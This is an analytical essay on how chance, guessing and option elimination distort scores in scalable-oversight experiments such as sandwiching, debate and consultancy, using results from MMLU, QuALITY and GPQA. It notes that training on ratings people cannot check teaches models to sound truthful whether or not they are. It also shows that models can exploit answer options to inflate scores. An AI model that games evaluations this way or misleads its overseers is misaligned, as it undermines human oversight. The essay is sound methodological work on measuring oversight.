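# Chance, guessing and elimination in measuring what non-experts gain from AI oversight methods

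## What a sandwiching study measures, and where guessing enters

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Developers steer today's language models largely through human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Where they cannot, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Researchers have proposed several methods to address this, many of which use AI to assist the human judge. These methods are hard to test, because if nobody can check the system's answers, nobody can check whether a method led people to the right ones.

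In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested an approach she called sandwiching, which does not require waiting for a system that outdoes everyone. Researchers pick a task at which a present-day model is more capable than some people and less capable than others, and ask the less capable group to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable one. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had learned from more medical research than any one clinician, but also from a good deal of outdated research and amateur opinion. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Clinicians would mark the result at the end.

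Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the suggestion into an experimental design and ran a first, simplified version at the AI company Anthropic. The design involves non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some knowledge or skill that it needs. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it when simply asked the question. The experts can do the task, but serve only as examiners. Any hint from them during the work would invalidate the test, because the experiment simulates a future in which no expert is good enough to give hints.

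Researchers then compare three scores. The unassisted baseline is what the non-experts score without the model or the method. The assisted score is what they score with the method, and the difference between the two is the oversight gain. The expert ceiling is the score of experts, or of people with full information, which shows how much room for improvement there was. The model's own score is also needed for comparison. Anyone could reach it by copying the model's answers, so an assisted score that only equals it is poor evidence of oversight.

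In the full design, the non-experts adjust or retrain the model until they are content with it, the experts examine the result, and the researchers revise the method and start again. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design by limiting participants to talking to the model and replacing the experts with an answer key. Guessing enters because an answer key needs questions with definite answers, and multiple choice is the easy way to get them. Each question then has one right option and one or more wrong ones, which test designers call distractors. A person who picks blindly from k options is right with probability 1/k. This expected score, called the chance floor, is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

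Most sandwiching studies have used fixed answer options, but the method does not require them. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) kept the same three roles but had users (mostly language models playing non-experts) steer a model towards a requirements document for a website. They scored each document by the fraction of the intended requirements it met. This score has no 1/k floor, but it does have a soft one, because OpenAI's coding tool Codex met 48% of the requirements working only from the user's opening request.

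### Debate and consultancy

Oversight methods differ mainly in what the model does for the judge, and three arrangements recur in the experiments.

In debate, two models or two people argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each side has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the judge reads the exchange and then chooses an answer.

In consultancy, one model or person argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time. The judge can ask the consultant questions but does not hear from an opponent.

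In open consultancy, the consultant model chooses which answer to argue for. The judge therefore receives advice that is right as often as the model's own answers are, which may be much more than half the time.

Michael and colleagues, at New York University, ran debate and consultancy with human judges and called their experiment a variant of sandwiching. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran all three arrangements at Google DeepMind, with language models also serving as judges. When their consultant could choose which answer to argue for, it chose the right one on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Both teams gave the judge only two options, so a judge who ignored the arguments and guessed would still have scored about 50%.

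Kenton and colleagues also show that an expert ceiling can be measured without experts. On their reading tasks, the judge normally answers without seeing the article, and to set the ceiling they give the same judge the full text. This comparison is cleaner than most because the baseline and the ceiling differ only in the information the judge has.

Bowman and colleagues' own method was simpler than any of these. Participants chatted with the model and asked it whatever they liked. Kenton and colleagues liken this to open consultancy, which is fair in that nobody told the model which answer to defend. But the participant led the conversation, and the model received the question and its options only if the participant typed them in.

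### The question sets

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU test, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Crowdworkers without special training scored 34.5%, which is 9.5 points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

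The usual expert figure for MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile for the source examinations where they could find it (around 87% for medical licensing) and made what they call an educated guess for the others. The estimate is good enough to show that non-experts score far below experts, but too imprecise to support a claim that a method has closed an exact fraction of the gap.

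*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) tests reading. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read passages and write four-option questions on them. The passages, many of them old science fiction, average about 5,000 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). To find out which questions a reader could answer by skimming, they gave five other people 45 seconds each with the passage. On half of the 6,737 questions, most of these readers chose a wrong answer, and those questions make up the hard subset from which Michael and colleagues drew their questions. The human score of 93.5% is more reliable than the MMLU estimate because people actually took the test, but it is the score of a majority vote. Three new readers with no time limit answered 367 questions, and Pang and colleagues scored the answer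 that most of them chose.

The last recurring set is GPQA, a collection of very difficult science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Kenton and colleagues used it in two forms. In one, the judge and debaters see only the question and the options. In the other, the debaters also see an article that explains the answer, but the judge does not.

### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

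Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and split them into two groups of five, one for MMLU and one for QuALITY. Everyone in a group answered the same 100 questions with help from an AI assistant and then a different 100 without it. On QuALITY they had five minutes per question, though reading the full story would take 15 to 30. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful in conversation. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that they would get fewer than three quarters right if they simply let the assistant answer, and set a target of 80 or 90%.

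The accuracies, in percent, came out as follows.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess (chance floor) | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Non-experts alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, plain question | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The human rows, except the expert row, are averages over individuals. Participants also rated their confidence, and a vote weighted by those ratings did better than the individual average. For the best-prompting row, the researchers had the model reason step by step twenty times and kept the reasoning that a separate model scored highest. On MMLU they also showed the model being tested five questions with their answers, which amounts to a little expert help.

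So the oversight gain was 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, and on both sets the assisted participants beat the model's best score by about ten points. The second comparison is more impressive because participants must have either done more than copy the model or chosen well when to copy it. On MMLU, the model did no better than unassisted non-experts when asked plainly, so the claim that it outperformed them there depends on its prompted score.

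How far to trust the gains depends partly on the decision to leave one of the five people in each group out of the averages. That person did far better working alone than the other four, scoring 84% against their 57% on MMLU and 89% against their 49% on QuALITY, and also beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two people for not being non-experts in the sense the study required. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

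The exclusion makes sense because sandwiching needs people who cannot do the task, but it also lowers the baseline. With the fifth person included, the unassisted average rises to about 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. If the excluded participants had scored the same as their colleagues when assisted, the gains would fall to about 13 and 20 points. They may well have scored higher, in which case the gains would be larger than that. Bowman and colleagues concede that removing strong participants makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help.

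Using separate questions for the two conditions is sensible, since nobody can answer the same question afresh twice. But if one batch of 100 happened to be easier, the difference would show up as a gain or hide one. Order is less of a worry, because participants did the assisted questions first and saw the right answer after each one. Anything they learned should have raised their later, unassisted scores and made the gain look smaller. There was also little sign of learning, as accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

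"Non-expert" can also describe groups of very different ability. The Surge participants scored 57% on MMLU without help, while Hendrycks and colleagues' crowdworkers scored 34.5%. (Bowman and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other scores from human annotators on MMLU, and seem to have missed this one.) The questions were not the same, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. A study that recruited the crowdworkers would have started from a much lower baseline, and could have reported a larger gain from the same assistant.

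Luck also contributes to scores, because the answer options help everyone, including people who have no idea and are guessing. On QuALITY, the options may help by more than the chance rate suggests. Pang and colleagues trained a model on questions of this type and tested it with the passage removed, and it still chose correctly 43.3% of the time. The unassisted participants, who had five minutes with the story, scored only about five points more, though on a much smaller sample. The options also affected how assisted participants worked. Some of those answering MMLU questions found it useful to ask the model assisting them about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, which they couldn't have done without options.

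Even blind guessing adds more to low scores than to high ones, because only people who don't know the answer need to guess. If each participant on QuALITY either knew the answer or picked at random among the four options, which is a crude assumption, there should be about one lucky right answer for every three wrong ones. The non-experts working alone got about 51 questions in 100 wrong, so about 17 of their 49 right answers would be luck. By the same calculation, luck would account for about 14 of the model's 59 right answers, about 8 of the 77 that non-experts got with the model's help, and about 2 of the 94 that the untimed readers got, if their vote can be treated as one person's answers. Luck would then make up a third of the unassisted baseline, a tenth of the assisted score and about a fortieth of the expert ceiling.

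## Reading a gap on four-option questions: what the 25 percent floor does

The rough calculation that attributed a third of the unassisted QuALITY score to luck can be generalized to show which comparisons guessing distorts in a sandwiching study.

### The knows-or-guesses model

Suppose a person either knows the answer to a question or has no idea and picks evenly among the k options. Call the share of questions they know c. They get all of those right, plus one in k of the rest, so their expected accuracy p is

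p = c + (1 − c)/k

Multiply both sides by k, rearrange, and the known share comes out as

c = (kp − 1)/(k − 1)

With four options this is (4p − 1)/3, and with two it is 2p − 1. A score of 25% on four options converts to 0, a score of 70% converts to 60%, and a perfect score stays perfect. (All this assumes that people answer every question. Exams that allow blanks need a different version.)

The corrected score c rescales accuracy so that blind guessing earns 0 and perfect performance earns 1, which requires no theory of how people answer. Interpreting c as the share of answers people know requires assuming that they either know the answer or guess blindly. But people often know enough to rule out an option without knowing which of the others is right.

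When we compare two groups, the luck partly cancels:

p₁ − p₂ = (c₁ − c₂)(1 − 1/k)

So the multiple-choice format shrinks every difference in knowledge between two groups by the same factor, however much each group knows. The gap in scores is 75% of the gap in knowledge with four options and 50% with two.

| Options | Chance floor | How a 20-point difference in knowledge appears in the scores |
|---|---|---|
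| 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| 3 | 33% | 13 points |
| 4 | 25% | 15 points |
| 8 | 12.5% | 17.5 points |

Undoing the shrinkage does not make a result any more certain, because the margin of error grows by the same factor as the gap. A gap that was too small to distinguish from noise before the correction is still too small after it.

The two-option row matters for debate experiments. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after a human consultancy. The formula turns those scores into 68% and 48%, so debate's advantage grows from ten points to twenty. The 50% floor is appropriate for consultancy even if uninformed judges believe the consultant instead of guessing, because the consultant is right half of the time.

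### Converting the GPQA scores

The 25 percent floor affects how to read the well-known gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual figures. The set has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite spending over half an hour on average with free use of the web. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that, according to the paper, the experts later identified as flawed.

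The last column below is own arithmetic, and assumes that everyone either knew the answer or guessed evenly among all four options.

| Who answered | Accuracy | Known share |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 25% | 0% |
| Non-experts | 34% | 12% |
| Experts | 65% | 53% |
| Experts, after the discount | 74% | 65% |

Converting the raw scores to allow for guessing widens the gap between non-experts and experts from 31 points to 41. The experts' score goes from 1.9 times the non-experts' to 4.4 times. The conversion also implies that 22 of every 34 correct answers from non-experts were lucky guesses.

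The difference between the two groups' known shares is much more stable than the ratio. If the non-experts had scored 30% instead of 34%, their known share would have fallen to about 7%. The difference would have grown only from 41 points to 47, but the ratio would have jumped from 4.4 to 8. Near the floor, the ratio mostly reflects how close the lower group's known share is to zero, so I would be wary of any claim that experts know "several times" as much when the lower score is in the thirties.

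The 12% also depends on the model. People who knew none of the answers but could rule out one wrong option on every question would score 33%.

Comparing the experts' 74% with the non-experts' 34% would apply the discount only to the experts. Zollicoffer and colleagues give no discounted figure for the non-experts, whose score might also have risen.

### The share of the gap closed

Call a study's unassisted baseline u, its assisted score a and its expert ceiling e. The share of the gap closed is

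(a − u)/(e − u)

Correcting for guessing multiplies each score by k/(k − 1) and then subtracts 1/(k − 1). The subtracted constant cancels when we take the difference between two scores, and the multiplier cancels when we divide one difference by another. The share is therefore the same before and after the correction.

Bowman and colleagues' MMLU scores of 57.2%, 75.4% and 90.0% mean that the method closed 18.2 points of a 32.8-point gap, or 55%. Correcting for guessing changes the scores to 42.9%, 67.2% and 86.7%, but the method still closes 55% of the gap (24.3 of 43.7 points). Their QuALITY result is 63% with or without the correction. The correction multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor, so the proportion of errors that a method removes doesn't change either. On MMLU, errors fell by 43% on both scales.

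This makes the share a better number to report than the raw gain, since readers can compare a four-option study with a two-option study without correcting it first. But the share will still be wrong if the estimated ceiling is wrong. If experts would score 85% on the MMLU questions instead of the estimated 90%, the method closed 65% of the gap, and if they would score 95%, it closed 48%.

The proof also needs the same guessing rate behind all three scores, and there are several ways to lose that.

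Partial knowledge can raise scores without raising the number of answers people know. Suppose non-experts working alone know 20% of the answers and guess blindly on the rest, so they score 40%. With the method, they know 40% and can narrow the remaining questions to two options, so they score 70%. Experts know everything. The method closes half the gap in scores, but the share of answers non-experts know rises only from 20% to 40%, a quarter of the way to the experts' 100%. The standard correction for guessing doesn't help, because it assumes people guess among all four options whenever they don't know the answer, and it still shows half the gap closed.

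Mixing question formats causes a different problem. Suppose non-experts know 20% of the answers with or without a method, and experts know 90%. If researchers measure the baseline and the ceiling on four-option questions, guessing raises those scores to 40% and 92.5%. If they then test the method on two-option versions, the assisted score is 60%, and the method appears to have closed 38% of the gap when it closed none of it. In this case, correcting for guessing does work, as long as each score is corrected using its own number of options, k.

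In *MUSEBENCH*, Fan, Seo and colleagues (2026) test how well models understand films and other arts, using questions with between four and eight options. They point out that raw accuracy isn't comparable across such questions and that it mixes lucky guesses with understanding. For questions with one right answer, they report a chance-adjusted accuracy, on which random guessing has an expected score of 0. An accuracy of 40% converts to 20% with four options and 31% with eight.

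The last mistake is to take the scores from different sets of questions. If Bowman and colleagues' unassisted batch of MMLU questions was five points harder than the assisted batch, the share drops from 55% to 47%.

Published comparisons can mix scores from different sets of questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page ranks models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, with GPT-6 Astra on top at 96.3%. The page introduces the subset with scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, which Zollicoffer and colleagues report for all 448 questions. GPT-6 Astra is surely far ahead of the experts, but the page doesn't show by how much.

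### How people score below chance

The 25% floor is the average score of people who choose without regard to what the options say, but people who read the options can score below it.

On a hypothetical question, 15% of people know the answer. Of the rest, 60% choose a tempting wrong option and 40% guess evenly among all four options. Overall accuracy is then 23.5%, below the chance floor, and the formula gives a known share of minus 2% instead of 15%. A share can't be negative, so a negative result over a large sample is a sign that the knows-or-guesses model has failed, and rounding it up to zero would hide that failure.

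Distractors like this are a particular problem because a little knowledge can make a wrong answer more likely. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for suspicious questions by relating each model's answers to its general ability. It flags six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions in its analysis. On these six, weaker models seem to answer almost at random and stronger ones to converge on a single plausible wrong option.

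Six is not many, and a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. The audit assumes GPQA's key is correct because the subject matter is too hard for non-experts to check it. But if the key is right, a method that taught non-experts a little chemistry could lower their scores on such questions before raising them.

One simple check is to look at which wrong options people chose. Two people who each pick among three distractors with equal probability will choose the same one a third of the time. If they agree much more often than that, something is attracting them both.

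*ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, includes a check of this kind on eight experts, who averaged 73.3% on 600 questions. On the 414 questions that two or three of them missed, those who erred chose different distractors 77.5% of the time. The purpose was to find any distractors that were really valid answers, since the experts should have converged on those. A sandwiching researcher could do the same count with answers already on file to see whether non-experts' errors look like guesses.

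### Questions that non-experts got wrong

Scores can also fall below the floor because of how researchers choose the questions, even without tempting distractors. People building a hard test often try the questions on non-experts and keep those that most of them get wrong. Those non-experts will then tend to score below 25 percent on the questions that were kept, even if they were guessing blindly.

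Suppose three screeners guess on every four-option question, and we keep a question if at least two of them get it wrong. All three are wrong with probability (3/4)³, or 27/64. Exactly one is right with probability 3 × (1/4) × (3/4)², which is also 27/64. So the kept questions divide evenly between those with no right answers and those with one right answer out of three. The screeners' average accuracy on the kept questions is therefore half of one third, or 16.7%.

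Three new people who guess on the same questions will score 25% on average. The questions are no harder than the ones we threw away, because we kept them only because the first three people were unlucky on them.

If we took 16.7% as the unassisted baseline and then tested a worthless method on new participants, the method would appear to add 8.3 points. With an expert ceiling of 90%, it would appear to close 11% of the gap.

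More screeners reduce the effect for blind guessers. With five, they average 20.6% on the questions that most of them miss. But the bias can be larger when the screeners know something, as with the hard half of QuALITY, for which five timed readers screened each question. Pang and colleagues paid these readers 20 cents per right answer, and the bonus averaged $1.03 on a ten-question task, so they were right about half the time.

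In an extreme case, all the questions would be equally hard, and every timed reader would have an even chance of answering each one correctly. Half the questions would still be in the hard subset. The screeners would score 31% on them, and new readers under the same time limit would score 50%. This time the worthless method would seem to gain 19 points, about a third of the distance from 31% to the 89.1% that Pang and colleagues' untimed readers scored on the hard questions.

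The real effect must be smaller, because the hard questions are in fact harder. The untimed readers scored 97.0% on the easy half. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested, which had no part in choosing the questions, scored 55.4% overall and 46.7% on the hard subset. Only testing new timed readers could show how much of the screeners' failure was due to difficulty and how much to bad luck.

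Bowman and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by drawing their QuALITY questions at random from the whole validation set and measuring the baseline on their own participants.

According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, GPQA Diamond includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-expert validators got wrong. The experts who vetted the questions therefore score 100% on Diamond by construction.

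*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, reports that the company recruited a new group of experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to the news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

That is a fall of 30 points, and it leaves the new experts much closer to the 65% that experts scored on the full set. Bad questions can explain only a little of it. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had specialists recheck Diamond and marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the original authors. Even if every new expert missed all seven, their score would drop by only 3.5 points. The new experts may have been less well matched to their questions than the original validators were, but some of the fall is surely because good luck had raised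 the first group's score.

The choice of ceiling matters as much as the choice of baseline. A method that took non-experts from 34% to 52% would close half of the gap to a 70% ceiling, but only 27% of the gap to a 100% ceiling.

### Measuring the baseline again

The remedy is to measure the baseline on a fresh sample of non-experts who come from the same population as the assisted participants, had no part in choosing the questions, and answer the same questions with the same options and time limit. If experts also helped to select the questions, the expert score should also come from a fresh sample.

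In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) cut QuALITY questions to two options. They kept a distractor if at least three of five hurried readers had chosen it, or if most readers who had finished the passage named it as the best distractor. On a question that met the first criterion, at most 40% of the hurried readers were right, so their answers would have been a very poor baseline for a two-option experiment, where random guessing is right 50% of the time.

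Parrish and colleagues instead collected new answers from 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the passage. Each worker rotated through three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with selected quotations, and the passage with quotations and arguments for both answers. Nobody judged the same question twice. Quotations raised accuracy over the passage-alone baseline, but adding arguments brought no clear further benefit.

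Measuring the baseline on the assisted participants themselves takes fewer people than recruiting a separate unassisted group. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people rate how likely each possible answer was before and after talking to a model. The baseline and assisted scores then come from the same people on the same questions, so easier questions or more able participants can't be mistaken for a gain. However, someone who has just committed to an answer may look for reasons to keep it, a problem that a separate unassisted group avoids.

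Researchers who have already screened their questions and can't afford another round can still divide the screeners before looking at their answers. With five screeners per question, answers from three can determine which questions stay, and answers from the other two can supply the baseline. Two answers per question give a noisier estimate than five, but selecting the questions no longer biases it downwards.

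## Partial knowledge: how ruling out options raises a score without the answer being known

The knows-or-guesses model does not account for someone who knows a little. A reader may not remember who sent the letter in a story but may still be sure it wasn't the captain, who was dead by then. Ruling out the captain leaves three of the four options, which raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 4 to 1 in 3.

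Suppose a person can safely rule out j distractors on a question with k options, and picks evenly among the options that remain. Their expected accuracy is

1/(k − j)

With four options, each distractor they rule out adds more than the one before.

| Distractors ruled out | Accuracy | Corrected score | Step in accuracy | Step in information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | | |
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 8 points | 0.42 bits |
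| 2 | 50% | 33% | 17 points | 0.58 bits |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 50 points | 1 bit |

The last column measures what the person has learned, in bits. One bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so settling a four-option question takes two bits. Narrowing n options to m gives log₂(n/m) bits. Ruling out the first two distractors provides half of the information but only a third of the rise in accuracy.

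Early learning therefore barely shows up in the scores. A method that taught blind guessers to rule out one distractor on every question would raise their accuracy by eight percentage points. But if everyone is still guessing and each condition has 100 answers, luck alone will produce a gap of more than eight points, in either direction, about one time in six.

The table also assumes that people never discard the right answer. If the option they strike out is wrong with probability r, their accuracy is r/3. Striking out an option at random gives r = 3/4 and an accuracy of 25%, the same as a blind guess. Someone who is right about the discarded option nine times in ten scores 30%, only five percentage points higher.

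### Two readings of 34 percent

If the non-experts who scored 34% on GPQA guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew 12% of the answers. But they could have scored 33.3% without knowing any answers, by ruling out one distractor on every question and guessing among the other three options. Knowing 1% of the answers as well would have brought their score to exactly 34%. They could also have reached 34% without knowing any answers, by ruling out two distractors on 36% of the questions and guessing blindly on the other 64%.

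A right answer is worth a different amount under each of these readings. Chernoff (1962), in *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, proposed crediting each right answer with the share of people who knew it divided by the share who got it right. That credit is 12/34, or about a third, on the first reading, and about 3% on the reading with one known answer in a hundred. Chernoff modeled partial knowledge separately, with its own scoring.

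More participants would not show which of these readings is right, because they all predict the same accuracy. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares ways of scoring multiple-choice tests, makes the same criticism of accuracy. Partial knowledge does earn points on average, though the total doesn't show which ones, so the paper is not quite right to add that accuracy gives no credit for it.

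People's wrong answers give a little evidence of whether they ruled options out. Two people who had both ruled out the same distractor would choose the same wrong answer on half of the questions they both missed, compared with a third for blind guessers. But if each had ruled out a distractor at random, the rate would also be a third, so a rate of a third doesn't show that people were guessing blindly. Asking people to cross out the options they are sure are wrong gives more direct evidence, as does asking the question without options, where the first reading predicts 12% and the others almost nothing.

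### When the wrong answer is plausible

Ruling out options is a legitimate way to reach a conclusion, as when doctors diagnose by exclusion. It is a problem for oversight because the options on a test include wrong answers that a capable model would never give.

Suppose a question has one right answer, one tempting wrong answer and two silly ones, and a non-expert cannot tell them apart. Method A shows the non-expert that the two silly answers are wrong, while Method B shows only that the tempting one is wrong. In the task that oversight is meant for, by contrast with the test, the model gives a single answer and the non-expert accepts or rejects it. Suppose the model gives the right answer half the time and the tempting wrong answer the other half.

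| | Accuracy on the four-option test | Accuracy in accepting or rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 25% | 50% |
| Method A | 50% | 50% |
| Method B | 33% | 100% |

Method A raises test scores by 25 points and Method B by eight, but in the real job Method A doesn't help at all and Method B works perfectly.

The example exaggerates how much Method A adds, because most non-experts can spot a silly option without help. Method A would also be useful if the model made silly mistakes, but stronger models should make fewer of those, and training on human ratings favors mistakes that people miss.

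Bowman and colleagues' MMLU result could include some gains like Method A's, since some participants asked the assistant about each option in turn, which is a good way to discard weak ones. The rise from 57% to 75% doesn't show how often this led people to recognize the right answer and how often it only improved their odds.

### Answer pooling

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use existing questions to estimate how much of a score comes from elimination. They combine the options from several questions about the same story, image or topic into one list. The model must then match each question with its answer, using each option at most once.

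Pooling five questions about one QuALITY story gives a list of 20 options. A blind guess at one question is then right 5% of the time instead of 25%. The chance of guessing all five correctly falls from about one in a thousand to one in 1.86 million (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16).

The pooled list of 20 options still contains the right answer to each question, so a model that recognizes the answer should score the same as it did with four options. A model that chose it only because the other three options looked worse now has 19 alternatives to rule out, many of them plausible because they describe events in the same story. Eltahir and colleagues use the term "elimination credit" for the accuracy lost when the options are pooled.

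All eleven models tested on text lost accuracy on both QuALITY and GPQA. The table lists seven of them, with accuracies in percent and the credit in points.

| Model | QuALITY, own options | QuALITY, pooled | Credit | GPQA, own options | GPQA, pooled | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 3.2 | 88.7 | 81.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6 | 87.3 | 4.3 | 64.8 | 56.6 | 8.2 |
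| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 13.7 | 42.4 | 35.4 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 20.4 | 65.5 | 50.8 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1 | 58.3 | 14.8 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.2 | 47.4 | 23.8 | 55.7 | 40.7 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 8.2 |

(The models answered with little or no reasoning first, so these scores are lower than the ones their developers advertise.)

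On QuALITY, the credit is largest for the weakest models, and pooling the options widens the gap between the best and worst models from 25 points to 46. The standard correction for guessing would have widened it only to 33. Pooling can also change which of two models scores higher. With the usual four options, gpt-oss-120b leads Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points, and with pooled options it trails by two, though Eltahir and colleagues do not interpret differences under three points. The ranking of two oversight methods could reverse in the same way if one of them mostly helped people rule out options.

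GPQA does not follow this pattern. The credit on it ranges from 1 to 15 points and is smallest for Gemma 3 12B, the model with the lowest score. That model scored 31%, so close to the 25% expected from guessing that there was little credit to lose.

The credit reflects more than elimination, because pooling also makes blind guesses less likely to succeed. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, from four options in the usual format and from all 20 in the pool. Its accuracy would fall by 4/15 of its original error rate with no elimination involved. For Qwen2.5-7B on QuALITY, that is about 8 of the 24 points it lost. Across the eleven models, fewer lucky guesses could explain between a third and a half of the credit on QuALITY (own arithmetic).

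Even that is probably too much, because the models rarely guessed across the whole list. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of their choices were among the question's four original options, compared with 20% by chance. An option about a character's motives goes with a question about motives, so a model can often find a question's own options before choosing among them.

Pooling can therefore also miss some elimination. A model that finds the question's own four options in the pool, discards two and guesses between the others still scores 50%, so it shows no credit. Something similar may have happened on GPQA, where Gemma 3 12B lost one point but would have lost 18 if it had guessed among all 20 options whenever it didn't know the answer. A small credit on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that a model recognized its answers.

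### Checking that the drop is real

A list of 20 options makes the task longer and more awkward, which might lower scores by itself. To test this, Eltahir and colleagues kept the questions, the right answers and the length of the list, but replaced every wrong option with a right answer from another group of questions. On QuALITY, five of the models averaged 75.8% with the usual four options, 59.6% with the ordinary pool and 84.2% with unrelated options. All eleven models scored at least as well with the unrelated options as in the usual format.

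The effect was larger on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions about images. Seven models averaged 39.5% in the usual format and 79.8% when they chose from a list of 30 with unrelated wrong options. A long list is easy when most of it is irrelevant, so the number of options on a test can be a poor guide to how many a person or model has to seriously consider.

This control rules out the length of the list as the main cause. It is less effective at ruling out a difficulty that arises only when a model has to keep comparing many plausible options.

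Pooling also requires that no other option in the pool correctly answers the question, a condition the original tests didn't need to meet. The writer of a QuALITY question checked it against its own three distractors, not against 16 options written for other questions. Eltahir and colleagues had three models look for a second correct answer and flagged a question when two of them named one. They flagged 113 of 1,500 questions (7.5%).

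That matters most for the strongest models. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3.2 points on QuALITY, and choosing a defensible alternative on fewer than half of the flagged questions would account for the whole loss. The weaker models lost 15 to 24 points, which is far too much to explain this way. The check is weaker on GPQA because there is no passage to compare the options against, so the screening models have to rely on their own knowledge of science.

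### Scores without the question

If wrong options are easy to discard, a test-taker may not need the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it the same way on new questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a two-option test of common misconceptions where chance is 50%.

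Adding options did not help in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, many of the extra ones written by a language model. The new distractors lower the expected score from blind guessing to 10%, but they also give more clues to anyone who isn't guessing blindly. Chandak and colleagues' model scored 41%. After correction for guessing, its score rises from 19% on MMLU to 34% on MMLU-Pro.

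Models can do this without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options and told them to use any strategy. Six scored between 39% and 49% on MMLU when they reasoned before answering, about what someone would score by ruling out one or two distractors on every question and guessing among the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues' crowdworkers, who could read the questions, scored 34.5% on the full test.

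Tricks explain only part of this. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces on ARC, a set of school science questions. In some, the model relied on shallow cues, such as picking the odd number out. In others, it discarded options that were false whatever the question was, recalled relevant facts, or tried to infer the missing question. When a model answered correctly after guessing the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.

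Working out an answer by elimination takes some knowledge and a set of options, and real oversight usually doesn't supply the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, reports that large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than when they answered freely. In a sandwiching study, a participant who pastes the options into the chat gives the assistant the same advantage. This raises the assisted score, but the gain won't carry over to questions without options.

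QuALITY has a related weakness, because models can often answer its questions without reading the stories. Before pooling, Eltahir and colleagues gave three models only the questions and options. At least two of the three answered correctly on 49.7% of 3,972 questions, compared with the 15.6% expected from blind guessing. Some of this may come from memory of the stories, which are old and public. Eltahir and colleagues dropped those questions, so their QuALITY credit covers only the remaining half, which depends more on reading the story.

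### What people do

All of these experiments tested models, and non-experts may rule out more or fewer options than models do. Some of the evidence on this comes from medical exams.

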